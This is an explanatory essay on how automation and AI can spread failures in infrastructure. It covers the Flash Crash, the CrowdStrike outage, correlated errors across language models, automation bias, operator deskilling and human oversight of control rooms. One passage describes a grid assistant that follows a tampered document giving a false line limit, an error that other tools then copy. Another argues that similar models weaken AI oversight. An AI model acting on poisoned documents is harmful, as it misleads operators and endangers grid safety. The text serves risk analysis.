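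At 2:32 p.m., in a market already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

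The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold large positions for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then began selling, and were soon largely passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All these trades counted as volume, so the selling program's rule made it sell faster while genuine buyers were disappearing. For example, if trading rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, even if most of the extra trades are the same contracts changing hands again.

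The same company had made a sale at least as large once before, using both manual trading and algorithms that used price and time as inputs. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, while the 6 May program finished in 20 minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. In individual shares, however, other safeguards made things worse. Many trading firms had systems that paused when prices moved suddenly, so that staff could check for bad data. Unlike the E-Mini pause, which stopped everyone in that market at once, these pauses took some traders out while others' orders kept arriving. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed so many buyers and sellers that some trades went through at a penny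 and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-Mini trades by individual account on the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as before it. These firms and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling, so they had little capacity to absorb a large sale. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last orders at the best price ahead of slower traders. On a calm day, the same behaviour only speeds up small price changes.

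Anyone who had tested these firms' programs on the three previous days would probably have found nothing wrong. Even a complete explanation of any one program would not have been enough to predict the crash, because each program's effect depended on what the others were doing.

The fund's share of the blame is less certain. The market-data company Nanex argues that the fund never submitted orders designed to trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its sell orders were designed to do so.

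### How an error travels between systems

In the Flash Crash, trouble spread through prices and trading volumes that every firm could see. On a grid, it can also spread through documents and data that one tool passes to another. Thapa and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, describe a scenario in which a grid assistant relies on a tampered document. After an operator accepts the assistant's unsafe advice, the resulting action may change protection settings, which determine when equipment disconnects itself, or the assumptions behind the next schedule for power generation. This puts more strain on neighbouring systems, even if nothing breaks at this stage. Other tools may then reuse the same false information, which makes the problem slower to contain and harder to recover from.

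Suppose the document gives a line's limit as 500 megawatts when the true figure is 400. The assistant approves an outage that will push 450 megawatts through the line. A scheduling tool copies the limit, and a monitoring tool that checks flows against the same record raises no alarm. An operator who compares the three tools finds that they agree, but only because they all took the limit from the same source. Thapa and colleagues begin with an attacker, but an outdated manual could cause the same error, much as an old wiki page misled the engineer at Amazon.

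AI could help a failure spread through a power grid in several ways. A bad demand forecast can lead to a bad generation schedule, which overloads equipment until protective relays disconnect it. Organisations that share a model can make the same error at the same time. AI systems meant to protect the grid can also amplify a disturbance if each one reacts to what a neighbouring system has just done, much as the trading firms' pauses did in 2010.

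According to Thapa and colleagues, linked software can also pass on an error as fast as it runs, whereas physical failures spread from one infrastructure to another over hours, which gives people time to respond. This slightly overstates the contrast, because when a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines immediately. AI probably adds the most speed where it replaces a person who carried information between systems, for instance by phoning a neighbouring control room, and who might have noticed that a number looked wrong.

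There is little direct evidence that AI tools that work well alone destabilise shared systems. Of the 226 sources in Thapa and colleagues' review, only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems, while 157 dealt with the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. These numbers reflect what researchers have written about, not how often such failures happen. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence sparse and say that such cascades are hard to observe.

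One proposal is to judge safeguards by how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour after it starts, including the minutes that people spend interpreting an alert and getting approval to act. Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco almost an hour after requests for help began to surge. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's automatic pause came about four and a half minutes after the steepest fall began, and by then the E-Mini had lost more than 5% of its value.

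## What happens when many operators depend on the same model?

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model or very similar ones, makes them more likely to fail at the same time. Such failures are harder to contain because the affected organisations cannot turn to one another for help. An operator cannot detect this risk from its own failure rate, which can stay the same while the chance that all operators fail together rises enormously.

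### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose ten grid operators each use an AI tool, and each tool has a 0.01 probability of failing badly in a severe storm. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in the same storm is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that a tenth of each operator's failures come from a cause that all ten share, such as a blind spot in a common model. Each operator still fails with probability 0.01, but the probability that all ten fail together is now about a tenth of that, 0.001, or one storm in a thousand. The expected number of failures per storm is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in both cases. The chance of at least one failure drops slightly, from 9.6% to 8.7%, because more of the failures fall in the same storm.

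Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If *p* is the probability that one operator fails, and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, then

probability that all fail ≈ β*p*

as long as the other failures are rare. The number of operators does not appear in the formula. With independent failures, each extra operator would make a total failure a hundred times less likely, but with a shared cause an eleventh operator makes almost no difference.

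The model is crude because its shared cause affects either every operator or none. It also needs a value for β, which engineers can estimate for pumps and valves from failure records. Nobody has comparable records for language models in control rooms, so the 0.1 here is only an illustration. Assuming that β is zero is no better justified. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, so a figure like 10⁻²⁰ always rests on an assumption of independence.

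### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent example of a shared cause was a fault in CrowdStrike's security software, not in an AI model. The software runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new descriptions of attackers' techniques. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of description had 21 fields, but the program that read it supplied only 20 values.

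Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because the tests and the first real updates had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July 2024, an update required a specific match in that field, and computers that received it crashed when they tried to read a value that did not exist. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, so it could not catch the problem on a small group of machines first.

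The CrowdStrike update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted government agencies. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, which used internet measurements to look for failures, found nearly 1,100 disrupted services at 759 US hospitals. More than half of these services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the total does not show how many patients the outage affected.

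The customers had each bought a well-regarded product, and most had no reason to ask who else used it. AI providers can create the same risk when they replace the model behind many customers' tools on one day. A model that has become worse at judging maintenance requests is harder to spot than a crashed computer because it still writes fluent answers, and operators may need weeks to notice the problem.

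### A few companies underneath

Organisations can also depend on the same company without buying the same product. Pendleton and colleagues note that a few very large cloud companies hold much of the information and computing that daily life relies on, and that several large outages have already shown the danger. Investment in AI is similarly concentrated. Thapa and colleagues list other things organisations may share, including training data, model weights, hardware, and the software that connects a model to documents and tools. For example, two utilities might buy assistants from different vendors and never learn that both run on the same model.

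AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps manage. Data centres need electricity and water, and their customers need working telecommunications to reach them. Most data centres have backup generators, but a utility could still lose its connection to a cloud-based assistant during a long blackout, when its staff have the most work to do.

### Would different vendors help?

An obvious remedy is to buy from several vendors, or to run several systems and take a vote. Engineers tried a version of this with ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

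In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases.

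Individually, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight failed at once. Programs from different universities failed together, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle between them either 180 degrees or zero.

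Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that the method was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

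Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. However, more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared a fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar partial benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain they would have had if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages.

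### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Operators who ask several models for advice, rather than for code, face the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models' mistakes were more alike than those of weak models, even when the models came from different companies.

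Measuring this requires some care, because good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a score that removes the expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

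Goel and colleagues compared 130 models using their version of a similarity score, in which zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Their version also takes into account which wrong answer each model prefers, and how strongly. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

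Newer models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked leading models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of its six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9

where *N* is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. Six opinions were thus worth about two. Changing brands made no difference, because judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, and Gemini judges had one of 0.40 with each other. Leading models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.

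The cause of these correlated errors is still unclear. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between small models' numerical estimates, and says that similar training text, the design of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce this result. The correlation also varies greatly with the task. Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74 on the 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), but 0.12 on the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). A buyer therefore cannot rely on published figures to tell whether two vendors' models make errors independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring this, and measuring it again whenever a model changes.

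Even accurate measurements of how pairs of operators fail together can miss the main danger, which is that all operators fail at once. In the example of the ten operators, the correlation between any two operators' failures is only about 0.1, yet a total failure is 10¹⁷ times as likely as it would be if failures were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together.

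Chen also measured directly how often all the models failed on the same problem. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted a little over 2%. With only 17 such problems, a few errors in the answer key would change the result noticeably. On 79 science questions, at least one model was always right when the answers were multiple-choice, but every model failed on ten of them without the options, which is how control-room staff mostly ask questions.

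Voting among models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. None of these studies tested decisions about grids or hospitals, so their correlations do not give a value of β for the storm example, but they do make zero implausible.

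### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

Monoculture can also do harm under ordinary conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can each have an incentive to switch to the same, more accurate algorithm, yet end up worse off than if neither had switched.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm and it wrongly ranks a strong candidate last, neither hires that person. If the second firm's staff had ranked the candidates themselves, that person would have had another chance.

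A small example shows how this can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, and each firm's staff do so 57% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings and one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's average result is:

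| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 6.19 each, when they could have had 6.21.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. These conditions fail under some models of how rankings err. An algorithm that is much better than the staff is worth sharing anyway.

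The losses also seem small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the drop is only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The result applies most naturally where organisations compete for the same thing, as utilities might for repair crews after a storm. Control rooms that each check their own lines do not compete in this way, and the rare shared failure matters more for them.

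### When sharing is the safer choice

One well-tested model can cause fewer failures in total than ten poor ones. Suppose ten operators use separate tools, each with an independent 0.01 probability of failing in a given storm. They then switch to one shared model that has a 0.002 probability of failing, and its failure affects all ten. The expected number of operator failures per storm falls from 0.1 to 0.02, but the probability that all ten fail in the same storm rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 0.002, or one in 500.

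Whether sharing a model is better depends on how much worse ten simultaneous failures are than one. If a single failure does 1 unit of damage and a total failure does *C* units, the separate tools cause an average of 0.1 units per storm and the shared model causes 0.002*C*. The shared model is better when *C* is below 50. If the damage simply added up, *C* would be 10, and the shared model would cause one-fifth as much damage on average.

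The research on correlated errors strengthens this argument in one respect. If a tenth of the separate tools' failures already have a common cause, their average cost is about 0.09 + 0.001*C*, and the shared model is better until *C* reaches 90. Operators lose less by standardising if their separate products already tended to fail together.

*C* is likely to be large where organisations serve as one another's backup. A grid operator in trouble can import power from its neighbours, and a full hospital can send ambulances elsewhere, but neither option works if everyone has the same problem. When a tool answers billing questions or decides which transformer to replace next year, failures at different organisations mostly don't make each other worse, so the more accurate shared model is probably the right choice. Sharing also speeds up repairs, because a fault that one customer finds can lead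 to a fix for all. CrowdStrike had about 99% of its Windows sensors back online within ten days.

Operators can reduce the shared part of the risk without giving up a good model. CrowdStrike now releases these updates to successively larger groups of machines and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Staged release works well for a fault that causes an immediate crash, but it would not catch a blind spot that only matters in a rare storm, because every group would run normally in good weather.

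For shared blind spots, a different kind of backup, such as a physics-based simulation of the grid, is more promising than a second language model. The simulation has not learned from the same text, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes. The simulation and the model can still both be wrong if they use the same record and it contains an incorrect line limit.

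## Can human operators catch the system's mistakes?

When several computer systems repeat the same wrong line limit, the last safeguard is usually a person who notices the mistake. Automation tends to erode the conditions this depends on. The classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), described how automating process plants and aircraft cockpits could make the human operator's job harder.

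### What automation leaves for people

Designers often automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. They automate the parts they know how to and leave the operator the rest, including taking over in situations the system cannot handle. These situations are the hardest, and the operator has had little practice with them.

Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process to a new level by hand. An experienced operator makes a few small adjustments and the process settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and the process swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like the inexperienced one. If the automation has just failed, the plant is probably also behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

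Operators' knowledge also fades when they rarely use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants then in use relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have these skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a process manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

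Watching for faults is difficult too. Experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can check its decisions only by judging whether they look acceptable.

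To correct an AI system, a person has to notice the error, have time to act, have the skill to do the job without the system, and have the authority to overrule it. Research on AI has mostly focused on whether people notice errors, and mostly in medicine.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were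 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the pretend AI was wrong far more often than the tools hospitals use. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the weakness may have more to do with taking advice than with machines.

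People can also miss a problem because the AI fails to flag it. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but the California grid assistant could cause the same kind of miss by wrongly passing a maintenance request as routine.

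The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly, while all four that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training in decision-making can help. But the two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to training.

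The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. An analyst with about three and a half minutes per request has a strong reason to accept advice that looks reasonable.

Experts trained to evaluate a language model's output critically can still be misled by its mistakes. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the doctors received the model's normal advice and scored 84.9% on average. The other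 half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged 73.3%. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

Fluent writing may also make mistakes harder to catch. Sánchez raises the concern that a language model's assured tone can convey more confidence than its answer deserves, although none of the studies in the review tested this directly. A reviewer may have no reason to question a confident guess, but could follow up if the model answered "I don't know."

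### Do explanations help?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people spot bad advice more easily when they can see the reasons for it. The study presented 457 US clinicians with up to nine written cases each of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. They then saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased model in another three. About half of the clinicians also received explanations based on the X-ray image.

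| Model shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have helped noticeably or done slight harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted obviously irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as low bone density.

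In Jabbour and colleagues' study, when predictions came without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. On these estimates, average accuracy would still rise if the biased model supplied less than about a fifth of the predictions (2.9 / 14.2 ≈ 20%). A hospital that tracked only average accuracy could therefore see an improvement while one group of patients received much worse diagnoses.

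Explanations may also add little when the AI is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

Both experiments used attribution methods, so the user still had to work out what the model had done with the highlighted parts of the image and whether that was a mistake. The results provide little evidence about whether a fuller account of the model's computation would help. Such an account would also have to be short enough for a busy person to use.

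### Where people and AI work well together

The strongest evidence for human–AI teams comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, where two people read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The AI-supported readers clearly did better than people alone, but no group had its scans read only by AI, so the trial cannot show whether the team was better than AI alone.

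In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, fifty physicians worked on written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. People can therefore also make the opposite mistake to automation bias, which is to ignore a machine that is correct.

Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains the difference. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a scan in moments, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial in the review tested this explanation, but it fits Bainbridge's argument and a much older result that Bainbridge cites. In that case, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made each decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. If Sánchez's explanation is right, a grid assistant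 should be more useful when it points to a particular line that might overload than when it labels a whole request safe.

### Failures that no single user can see

Some faults are almost impossible for even an alert user to notice from individual cases. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The tool was built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays, whose results Sánchez summarises. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

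The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would have flagged about 22 of them and missed 44, while raising roughly 160 false alarms.

A doctor on the ward saw none of these totals. One false alarm looks like ordinary caution, and a missed case produces no alert to question. To detect these errors, somebody has to compare the model's results for many patients with what actually happened. The hospitals relied on clinicians' judgement, but that did not replace this comparison. A control room that reviews outage requests one at a time would have the same problem.

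### Time to act

How long operators have to respond to a failure depends on the physical process. Bainbridge argued that people can handle a failure if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable, they should not build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking.

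Sharma and Pursiainen propose a similar division of work between people and machines for infrastructure. They would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to machines with built-in safeguards, because people are too slow. They would require a person's approval before the system acts to restore service after an outage.

People also react more slowly when the machine normally does more of the work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to the student. For the other half, it resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students who had only the highlighting resolved those faster.

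Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the same trade-off more generally. As automation takes on more, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The students also caught fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. This is worrying because an emergency in a control room raises everyone's workload just when the automation is most likely to fail.

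The students had less than two hours of training, so the effect may be larger or smaller for professionals. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2026) studied working controllers' workload and willingness to use AI, but not their ability to catch its errors.

Handing everything to a machine has not been safe either. Behr (2021), in *Wanted*, reported on an international competition in which AI programs tried to keep a simulated power grid running. Some performed better than people on ordinary measures, but the organisers noted that such programs eventually failed in some emergencies that people could probably have solved. They recommended pairing AI with human controllers. AI has improved a great deal since then, but such a pairing still leaves people to handle the rare emergencies that worried Bainbridge.

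### Does the skill fade?

The most direct evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

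The drop was statistically significant, even after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and become less focused without it. But Poland also suspended its national screening programme, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations. That could mean that the tool made up for part of a loss of skill, or that busier clinics and different patients lowered the detection rate with and without AI.

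Later studies are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was about the same as the first.

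The Polish and Norwegian results are both consistent with a modest fall in adenoma detection. Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the estimated fall was 7%, with an interval from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 examinations over three years. It found no decline without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, cautions that it took place at a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI system.

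Experienced doctors probably do not lose much skill within months. But even the less experienced doctors in Norway had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. None of these studies followed people who had used AI from their first day, the group to whom Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies most.

### Authority to overrule

An operator may notice a mistake in time, know what to do, and still not act. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish between systems that run unless a supervisor interrupts them and systems that cannot proceed without approval. They also note that the EU's AI Act calls for overseers with suitable training and authority. Some grid software goes further, assisting operators but leaving every decision to them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one such control-room tool, GridOptions.

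Formal authority to reject a system's advice is worth less if using it is risky. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Grid analysts could face a similar choice. If an analyst rejects the assistant's advice and delays a repair, the delay is visible at once, but if the rejection prevents an overload, there may be no evidence that it did. As one remedy, Sánchez discusses having clinicians record why they accepted or rejected each recommendation. From such records, managers could at least see whether anyone ever disagrees with the system. If nobody has rejected its advice for months, either the advice is excellent or people are approving it as a formality.

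### Training, practice and interfaces

Changing what operators see on the screen is one of the best-supported ways to help them catch mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

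The traffic light was based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Other models can probably spot an error that researchers planted on purpose. They may be less help with an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues found. The light could then turn green for bad advice and make a doctor more confident in it. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

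Warning operators that the AI makes errors may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), volunteers classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and they were less likely to adopt its bias when warned about its errors. Griffiths and colleagues' result suggests that software could instead highlight a problem and leave the decision to the operator. This means more work for operators on ordinary days, so it makes most sense for decisions where it would be dangerous for an operator to be slow in taking over.

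To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Where manual control is impractical, operators can practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but teaching fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. These were suggestions for discussion, and no trials had shown how much practice is enough.

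Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A control room could instead have analysts review a random sample of outage requests before they see the assistant's advice. This would give them regular practice and show whether their unaided judgement was getting worse. Sánchez similarly proposes that hospitals audit how well clinicians perform without AI and how often they override it. Nobody has yet tested whether such audits make patients safer. These checks would also take staff time, and Bainbridge expected the most reliable automated systems to need the most, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

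## Can the parts of a large network be given meanings?

An operator who could see how a model arrived at its advice could judge the advice by more than whether it looks reasonable. To explain this, researchers need to divide the network into parts they can describe in words. Neurons are the obvious parts to try, but for years most of them appeared to have no clear meaning.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

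A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons becomes active when a picture shows a cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* sets out the standard interpretation, which was that cats and cars have nothing relevant in common and the neuron just happened to respond to both. A researcher cannot tell from this neuron's activity alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

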